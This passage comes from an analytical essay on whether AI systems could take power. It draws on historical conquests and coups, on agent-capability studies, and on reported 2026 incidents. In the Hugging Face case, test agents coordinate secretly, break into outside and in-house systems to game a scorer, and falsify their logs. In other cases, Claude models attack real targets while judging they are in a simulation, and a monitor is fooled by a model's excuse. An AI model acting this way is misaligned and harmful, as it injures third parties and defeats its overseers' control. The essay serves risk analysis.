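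These cases are good evidence that a small force can sometimes defeat a much larger society without starting out stronger than all of it. An AI might likewise recruit human factions, each hoping to use it against a rival. The cases are much weaker evidence about intelligence, because nobody in this debate claims that the Spanish were more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Inca. Kokotajlo has to assume that superior intelligence would give an AI the kind of advantage the Spanish got from experience. An AI's opponents would also know far more about it than the Inca knew about Pizarro, since people would have built it, tested it and perhaps argued for decades about whether it would betray them.

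No one has ever conquered the whole world, either. A participant in the same discussion estimated that the largest premodern empires ruled about 60 million people. The Mongols ruled about 110 million, but within a generation their empire split in a war of succession. Long distances and disloyal heirs might be much smaller problems for an AI, particularly if copies of it governed every province.

### Coups

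A coup is a closer match for an AI that already works inside a government or an army. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) defined a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive. They counted 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne announced substantial revisions to the data, but the success rate has been stable so far. *Coups and regimes* uses a later version of the data with 491 attempts and reports that about half succeeded.

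That is a high success rate for a small group acting against a whole state, but the rate depends on what the researchers count. Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumours, because they are hard to verify and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, includes conspiracies. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Counting the conspiracies lowers the success rate from 54 percent to 41 percent.

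*Coups and regimes* adds that failed plotters risk prison or death, so they would not act without some assurance of success. It also notes that there were 491 coups in more than 12,000 country-years (one country for one year), a rate of only about 4 percent. So the typical would-be usurper probably has less than an even chance of taking power, since the even chance applies to insiders who decided that the time was right to act.

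The standard for success is also lower here than in the risk argument. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its leaders hold power for at least seven days. An AI that controlled a government for a week and then lost it would meet this standard without disempowering humanity.

*Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, examines why some coups succeed. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, where each officer wants to do what the other officers are doing. He rejects the views that it is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins.

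A simple example shows why beliefs about who will win matter so much. Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 10, being on the losing side at 0, and loyalty to the government at 2. If p is the chance that the rebels win, joining them is worth 10p and staying loyal is worth 10(1 − p) + 2, so the officer should join if p is above 60 percent. An officer who instead values siding with the rebels at 2 should join if p is above 40 percent. If both officers are confident that the same side will win, both will choose that side, and their choices will help make the belief come true.

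This is why rebels try to seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) retells Singh's account of the attempted Soviet coup of 1991. The plotters had far more power than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, but Yeltsin's side convinced people that soldiers were deserting in great numbers. The plotters lost confidence in their troops and called off their attack on the parliament.

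Orbach accepts much of this but thinks Singh's evidence is too narrow, because seven of the eight coups he studied closely took place in Ghana. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers were starting to think a rebellion would win until the emperor ordered the army to suppress it, and hardly anyone would defy an emperor they considered divine. In Turkey in 2016, rebels took over a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the nation by phone and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. People's beliefs about legitimacy can therefore limit which announcements they find credible.

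An AI that was very good at persuasion, or controlled what officials saw, might do well in such a game. If its fellow plotters were copies of itself, it could also avoid the usual problem of having to trust people who are breaking their oaths. But officers usually join a coup expecting another human government, and they might be much less willing to support an AI. That reluctance would protect people only if the officers knew they were supporting one. An AI could work through a human leader, and many of those who obeyed might never learn that it was involved.

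### Corporations and states

Grace's last objection is that the argument for AI risk also applies to corporations. Corporations are goal-directed, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right goals, and they can do things far beyond the ability of any individual. The argument therefore seems to imply that corporations will take control of the future from people. Corporations do cause harm and seek power, but people don't generally consider them an existential threat.

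Someone could reply that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, or that they aren't intelligent or coherent enough. Grace argues that the argument about AI must then include these conditions and show that AI differs from corporations.

Defenders of the risk argument answered that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Each employs a relatively small number of people, who only partly share its goals and are hard to coordinate. Groups of people also can't increase their abilities as far as AI systems can. For example, a company that wants another thousand engineers has to hire them from the same population as its rivals, while an AI developer with enough computers can run another thousand copies. The defenders do think competition between companies could eventually lead to very bad outcomes, but much more slowly than AI is improving.

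The reply identifies a real difference, but relying on it means conceding Grace's point about the form of the argument. Being goal-directed, having bad goals and being more capable than any individual are not enough to create the danger. The danger comes from being able to grow without depending on people, and its size depends on how far AI systems can do so. The difference would also shrink if corporations replaced most of their staff with AI agents, since those corporations could then grow in the same way.

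At least one corporation has taken over a large territory. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal after winning over Mir Jafar, who commanded the ruler's army. Eight years later the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Bengal's people could not restrain the company, but the British state eventually could, and in 1858 it took over the company's territories in India. If an AI defeated one country, the outcome for humanity might similarly depend on whether anyone stronger remained to overrule it.

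States are the clearest case of collective agents that control individuals, since a government can imprison almost any of its citizens. But a state needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and governments have fallen in coups when enough soldiers changed sides. An AI would face the same danger if it relied on human officials, but not if it ran automated factories and armies.

### Failed attempts that nobody remembers

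All these comparisons have a selection problem, which is most serious for the conquests. If every battle were a coin toss, an army would have a one in 512 chance of winning nine in a row. Among 512 such armies, we would expect one to do so by luck alone, and people would probably remember only its commander. To learn how often small forces conquer large societies, we would have to count the failures too.

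When asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. If only Cortés and Pizarro count as successes, the success rate is between 14 and 25 percent. But the failed parties may not belong in the count, since most never found an empire to conquer. Kokotajlo also said there were probably failed attempts to conquer India, but he did not know how many.

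Kokotajlo offers two reasons to think that luck and selective choice of examples don't explain the pattern. The first is that, after learning about Cortés and Pizarro, Kokotajlo predicted that there would be similar stories from the period, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. This is weak evidence, because a search for famous conquerors will mostly find people who succeeded. The second, stronger reason is that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell. Starting from the targets instead of the conquerors avoids part of this selection bias, but two cases are few, and less centralised peoples, such as the Mapuche of southern Chile, held out against the Spanish for centuries.

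The coup data are more useful because researchers looked for failures systematically, but the data also omit most people who considered a coup and decided against it. The examples that favour scepticism are selected too. Intelligence looks unimportant if we compare elephants with gnats and decisive if we compare humans with chimpanzees, and nobody has drawn a random sample of contests between opponents of unequal intelligence. Even in such a sample, the opponents could not copy themselves, and most would be far closer in ability than people and a superhuman AI would be.

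## What experiments show about AI agents reaching their goals

Researchers can run the same AI agent hundreds of times and count its failures, which is impossible with historical cases such as the conquistadors. But in most of these experiments, the agent pursues a goal that the researchers chose, over hours or days, and nobody tries to stop it, which makes success easier.

### The length of task that agents can finish

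METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. The agent itself may finish much faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on largely software tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 was only 2 hours and 17 minutes.

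The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of human working time had a systematic error. If the estimated horizon were 27 hours, the true horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

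Long tasks are also scarce, which makes estimates of long horizons imprecise. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and only four reliably.

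Each doubling of the time horizon also doesn't represent an equal gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Success rates in ordinary work are lower and very uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks that the company's staff give to coding agents. In October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79 percent of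 jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 percent of jobs that involved writing code to serve models to users.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as proof that benchmarks exaggerate what AI agents can do. Naam extrapolated METR-style horizons from a general index of AI capability and compared them with horizons from company data. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples depend on the extrapolation, and staff may give agents tasks that are badly specified or impossible, but these problems are unlikely to explain the whole of such a large gap. Naam plausibly attributes it to benchmark designers' preference for tasks that a computer can mark, which are less messy than real work.

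Tests of less tidy work point the same way. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on the group's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

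Gaining power would involve a lot of work of this second kind. For example, an agent couldn't run a unit test to find out whether a general is about to change sides. Some other parts of a takeover would closely resemble METR's tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, where the agent can see at once whether it has succeeded.

### A constant chance of failure

If an agent can do an eight-hour task, it isn't obvious why it should fail at a 16-hour one, which might be just two eight-hour tasks in a row. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple answer in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of (human) working time, and must avoid one in every hour to complete the task. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25 percent chance of getting through Monday's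 and Tuesday's. In general:

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T)

- S(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that would take a person t hours.
- T is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50 percent time horizon.

For an agent with a half-life of 27 hours, the formula gives an 80 percent success rate on tasks of about 8.7 hours and a 99 percent rate on tasks of about 23 minutes. At 270 hours, or ten half-lives, the success rate falls to about 0.1 percent. If the formula is right, such an agent would almost certainly fail at a year-long plan, even if nobody opposed it.

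The model treats a task as a series of steps that fails if any one step fails, so it leaves little room for recovery, but real agents can go back and correct mistakes. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent has a 3 percent chance of making a mistake at each step. If every mistake is fatal, it succeeds 54 percent of the time. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, it succeeds 94 percent of the time.

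But repairing a fixed share of mistakes only lengthens the half-life, and METR's figure of 27 hours already includes whatever repairs the agents made. An agent can do better than the curve beyond 27 hours only if its chance of failure per hour falls as the task goes on. That could happen if most fatal mistakes came early, for instance because the agent misunderstood the assignment, or if longer tasks gave it more opportunities to find earlier mistakes. People seem to do better than the curve. In the METR data that Ord used, they succeeded at about 50 percent of tasks that took an hour and a half. The formula then predicts less than 1 percent for 12-hour tasks, but people succeeded at more than 20 percent.

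Ord has since changed his mind about AI agents too. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepted a reanalysis that adds a second number, k, to the model:

S(t) = 0.5^((t / T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the old formula. If k is below 1, the chance of failure per hour falls over time. The reanalysis put k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and k had barely changed as models improved. With the same 27-hour horizon, the three values give very different results:

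| | k = 1 (constant) | k = 0.6 (AI agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length for 80% success | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Task length for 50% success | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| Success at 270 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower k makes an agent less reliable at short tasks and much more reliable at very long ones. GPT-5 fits this pattern. The constant model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes from GPT-5's 50 percent horizon, but METR's figure was 25 minutes.

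OpenAI's data from October 2026 also suggest a low k. Under the constant model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a rate of 46 percent in the two-to-four-hour band predicts about 21 percent in the next band. The actual rate was 35 percent, which gives a k of roughly 0.44. The March figures give nearly the same k.

This doesn't prove that the agents are recovering from mistakes. If some tasks are harder per hour of work than others, the agent soon fails the hard ones, and the long tasks it completes are mostly easy ones. The average success rate then falls more slowly than the constant model predicts, even if that model is right about every task. Ord also warned that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the one with k, and that the two curves give estimates that differ twentyfold for the length of task an agent can complete 99 percent of the time. Nobody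 knows how reliable these agents are at the extremes, and a plan to take control of the world would be an extreme case.

### Second attempts and opposition

A 50 percent success rate is enough for an agent that can check its work and start again. Ten independent attempts would give it a 99.9 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A bank robber can't keep trying like this, because the first failure brings the police. So whether a 27-hour horizon makes an agent dangerous depends partly on whether its failures are visible and what consequences they have.

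As Ord pointed out, METR's original suite involved no interaction with other agents and set only lax limits on resources. Opposition can stop even an agent that never makes a mistake. If its plan takes 30 days, with a 5 percent chance each day that somebody discovers and stops it, it succeeds only 21 percent of the time. If it works ten times as fast and finishes in three days, it succeeds 86 percent of the time. Speed therefore matters more in a contest than on a benchmark. So does the ability to avoid detection, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

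### Steady pursuit of a wrong goal, or a hot mess

An agent that fails could be steadily pursuing something its developers didn't want, or it could just be inconsistent. The difference affects whether a misaligned agent would achieve its goals, because an agent that does something different every time is unlikely to carry out a long plan against opposition.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting the errors of AI models into two parts:

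error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far an agent's average result is from the target, and *variance* is how much its results differ between attempts. Suppose a shop wants an agent to stock a fridge with ten bottles. One agent always leaves 13, so its squared error is 9, all of it from bias. Another leaves 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Its squared error is also 9, but its average is ten, so all of the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

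Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance between attempts. The pattern also held among answers to the same question, so it can't be fully explained by harder questions taking longer. Answers with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as those with less, but variance accounted for a larger share of their errors.

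Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

That inference goes further than the measurements. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the variance falls. Suppose a small model has an error of 40, of which 20 is variance, and a larger model has an error of 10, of which 8 is variance. Incoherence is 50 percent in the small model and 80 percent in the larger one, even though the larger model has less variance.

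The experiments also measure how models miss targets that people set for them, so a capable system with a hidden goal might answer every question correctly and show no error of either kind. Of the two kinds of error, inconsistency is easier to correct. If nine independent copies of the second shop agent each proposed a number of bottles and the shop used the average, the squared error would fall from 9 to 1. Averaging would not reduce the first agent's error. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduced incoherence, which matters if AI systems work in large groups. However, averaging does not help when an agent can take an action only once.

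### Keeping to a goal over time

To achieve a long-term goal, an agent has to keep pursuing it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal in their opening instructions and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift increased along with the agents' tendency to imitate patterns in the text they had accumulated.

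Goal drift would hinder an agent with a bad goal as much as one with a good goal. But in this experiment, the goal came from instructions, whose influence can weaken as more text follows. A goal learned in training might last longer, and an agent can also keep notes of its goal.

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) gave models a longer task, running a simulated vending machine business that started with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but its worst run finished below $500. Every model had runs that went wrong, including one in which the agent tried to report its daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Often the model had misunderstood a delivery date and never recovered.

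Newer models did much better. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, reported in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 over a simulated year in a later version of the test. It did so partly by promising refunds it didn't pay and, in a version with competing machines, by organising price-fixing. This is a small example of an agent reaching its goal by means most people would object to, although nobody in the simulation was equipped to stop it.

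In 2025 Anthropic's Project Vend let a Claude model run a small shop for real customers in the company's office. Staff talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. A second phase with better models and tools largely ended the losses. But when journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tried out a similar AI-run vending machine later that year, they persuaded the agent to give its stock away. Each of these agents was trying to make money, and each did worst when people set out to exploit it. The models are now old, and their training to be helpful made them unusually easy to exploit, so these results are weak evidence about how a strong agent that distrusts people would do.

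### How far skill makes up for a handicap

Games are the best-controlled contests between unequal opponents. Chess players use the Elo system, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

Here A and B are the two players' ratings, and E is the first player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

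The best chess programs easily beat people in ordinary games. But in 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 in six games that Komodo started without one of its knights, so a very large advantage in skill wasn't enough to make up for one piece. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 280 points for Smerdon. If Komodo would have been 900 points ahead in a normal game, starting without the knight was equivalent to lowering its rating by nearly 1,200 points, though six games give only a rough estimate.

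Developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have since raised this limit by training versions specifically for handicap games. These versions have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting a knight down. An ordinary engine assumes its opponent will find the best reply, which is a poor assumption when the engine would lose to correct play. The special versions do better by keeping the position complicated and waiting for a human mistake. People make more mistakes when they have less time, so the handicap an engine can overcome depends on the time allowed as well as the engine's skill.

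If the same holds outside chess, people's initial advantage in resources would protect them most in a slow conflict that they understood, and least in a fast, confusing one. But chess leaves out a lot, including the chance to win over other people's soldiers, which is largely how Cortés won. The human player also knows that a game is in progress and can see every piece, which might not be true in a real conflict.

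In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well in general. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late. People could learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

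Pelrine could beat KataGo even though KataGo would beat nearly everyone who beats him. The Elo formula can't represent this, because it gives each player a single number. An AI that was better than people at almost everything might likewise have a weakness that people could use to stop it.

KataGo's developers trained it to recognise the trick, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) showed in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* that the weakness is hard to remove. They tested three defences: training on examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring.

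People would be rash to count on such a weakness in a conflict with AI. The attackers needed a great many practice games, and they could play as many as they liked against a fixed copy of KataGo. People can do something similar with an AI model while it is still in the laboratory, but not with one that has escaped and keeps changing. The weakness can also harm people who rely on one AI system to monitor another, because the monitored system may find an equally odd way to fool the monitor.

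### Cheating that spreads between agents

Earlier arguments about populations of AI systems depended on whether misaligned ones would act together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a limited version of this question in 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems and could see their teammates' submissions. One of the automated tests was defective, so an agent could pass it without solving the problem. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), the instructions forbade this and allowed agents to report the defect instead.

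After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent of agents cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the improper solutions, 34 percent of agents still cheated. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with no submissions to copy, where 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an improper solution accepted cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record.

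In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. After a cheat was planted, the overall rate of cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over successive rounds, though warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. Models also differed widely. According to Newsroom America, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's cheat accepted in 84 trials and spotted the faulty test every time. That is reassuring about Opus 5.5, but in a team of copies of a more susceptible model, nearly all might cheat.

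How far cheating spreads depends on the setting. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times. No agent copied the cheat. Mawer attributes the spread of cheating to the rules for accepting work, not simply to a bad example in the code.

Agents can also act against one another. Google DeepMind set 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*). One agent found a way to fool the grader, and the method spread within 27 minutes. In the end, 14 percent of the agents used it, but about a quarter reported it.

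These agents didn't need a shared long-term goal to copy a shortcut that helped with their immediate task, and they had little to lose by copying it. The experiments didn't test whether agents would keep a secret, trust one another and accept risks for a distant reward, as a conspiracy against people would require. But they do undermine the assumption, used in some of the more reassuring calculations about large populations, that each agent misbehaves independently of the others. They also show that an agent can decline to join in and still do nothing to stop the others. In Mawer's 200 runs, no agent removed the cheat.

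## What AI agents have achieved against their developers' wishes

When Rose Hadshar wrote *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* in 2023, there was good evidence that AI systems could learn goals their developers didn't want, but no public example of a system seeking power because of such a goal. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large international panel of experts, defined *loss of control* as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The experts concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

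Between July and October 2026, several developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers or taken other unauthorised actions. All the disclosures came after the Safety Report, although one of the intrusions had already happened, unnoticed, in January. Hadshar's finding is now out of date, because some of these agents sought access that their developers had tried to deny them. The Safety Report's finding sets a stricter standard, which no known case has met.

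### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a piece of software to break in and retrieve a secret. The agents worked in separate environments and were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, leaving more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the others were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

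The agents' apparent goal was to pass the test, and many of them had a task that nobody could complete in the intended way. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. This fits the rule for when a takeover attempt is worthwhile. An agent with an impossible task gets nothing from honest work, so its C is close to zero and even a small chance that cheating will succeed is worth taking.

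Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI gives more weight to another motive, the search for answers online, but also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag.

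Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets.

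None of this helped the agents pass. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. They were much better at gaining access than at working out whether they needed it. The case is therefore good evidence that agents can reach intermediate goals against real defences, but poor evidence that they will reach their final goals.

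### How long the agents went unnoticed

An agent sent the first known message to other agents on 12 May, during training. A team at OpenAI saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response didn't know how important this was. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, according to CyberScoop, but OpenAI let the run continue and acted only after the agents caused an outage on 4 July.

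OpenAI's engineers then closed the known security hole and rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day new agents had found other ways to communicate. OpenAI's staff weren't yet trying to stop the messages, because they hadn't understood what the messages were for, so this doesn't show the agents persisting against opposition.

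Hugging Face responded faster. The agents first extracted files from its servers early on 11 July, and it cut off their access on 13 July. Its staff noticed the intrusion with the help of AI, then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This supports Grace's point that people with AI tools can compete with AI agents. But the commercial models they tried first refused to examine the attack because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to use an openly available model on its own computers.

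Most of the agents had already stopped by the time Hugging Face locked them out. A large share stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, but don't know what it was or whether the agents would otherwise have found the method of cheating they were looking for. The attack's early end is therefore weak evidence about how well human defences work, because an unexplained shutdown stopped its main coordinators before Hugging Face acted.

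### Cooperation between the agents

Vaid's experiments on cheating left open whether agents would trust one another and accept risks for a shared purpose, but in July some did. Agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn something about the scorer. Coordinators recruited volunteers from agents that had little time left, and sometimes pressed reluctant ones to keep their promises. The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds, because many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag. Even so, agents willing to do this would be useful in a coup.

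As the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. Many of them wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

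The cooperation was also clumsy. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one accepted a signature without checking it. Human defenders might be able to mislead such a group by posing as members, although nobody tried this.

At least 20 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied considered tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent managed to falsify small parts of them. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. This is reassuring about their motives but less so about their abilities, because people read the same records to find out what an agent has done.

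These conclusions about motive are less certain than the counts of agents and messages. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not question the research model that had carried out most of the attack.

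### The intrusion into OpenAI's own computers

While Hugging Face was repairing its systems, agents again targeted OpenAI's. Between 13 and 19 July they gained full administrator access to a cluster of research computers that supported the company's test environments. Axios reported that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool.

The monitoring worked even with those credentials exposed. An alert on 19 July led staff to investigate and start shutting down the tests, and the next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

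No outsider has confirmed most of this. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the independent investigators to look only at events up to 13 July, which left out the takeover of the research cluster.

### Four intrusions by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered 141,006 test runs and described three break-ins. Anthropic added a fourth in September. In each case, a Claude model was working on an exercise much like OpenAI's, with a fictional target and a flag to retrieve. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but the company that built the exercises had left the connection open by mistake. The table shows the three cases Anthropic has studied in depth.

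| Model | Effect on real systems | Response to signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took a company's credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Noticed the signs, decided it was in a simulation and carried on |
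| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Misread the signs at first, then accepted that the target was real and stopped |

In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it had tried and failed to abandon its task. Anthropic didn't find that case until August. The first three cases dated back to April at the earliest, and Anthropic found them on 24 July, a day after it started looking. The two victims Anthropic had been able to contact by then hadn't noticed anything. In the Mythos 5 case, the software repository's security system removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the package had already run on the 15 systems.

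In July Anthropic thought the cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with the evidence altered, and found that making the environment look more real hardly changed what the model did, and that the model stopped only when given unambiguous proof that it was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about the harm it might cause.

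The most encouraging result was that the internal research model stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real. But in the same reruns, where Anthropic restarted it from earlier points, it usually kept attacking. Newer models behaved better in a simulated version of the exercise, though not reliably. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

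Anthropic also tested its monitors on the intrusions. Its new live monitors reliably caught them, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. An agent may therefore get past such a monitor by producing a convincing excuse, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

How often agents do this depends on the task and the conditions. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe as these four, which involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. Those transcripts covered all kinds of work, most of it unrelated to hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise that invited attacks, with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's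 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent.

### Smaller actions on real websites

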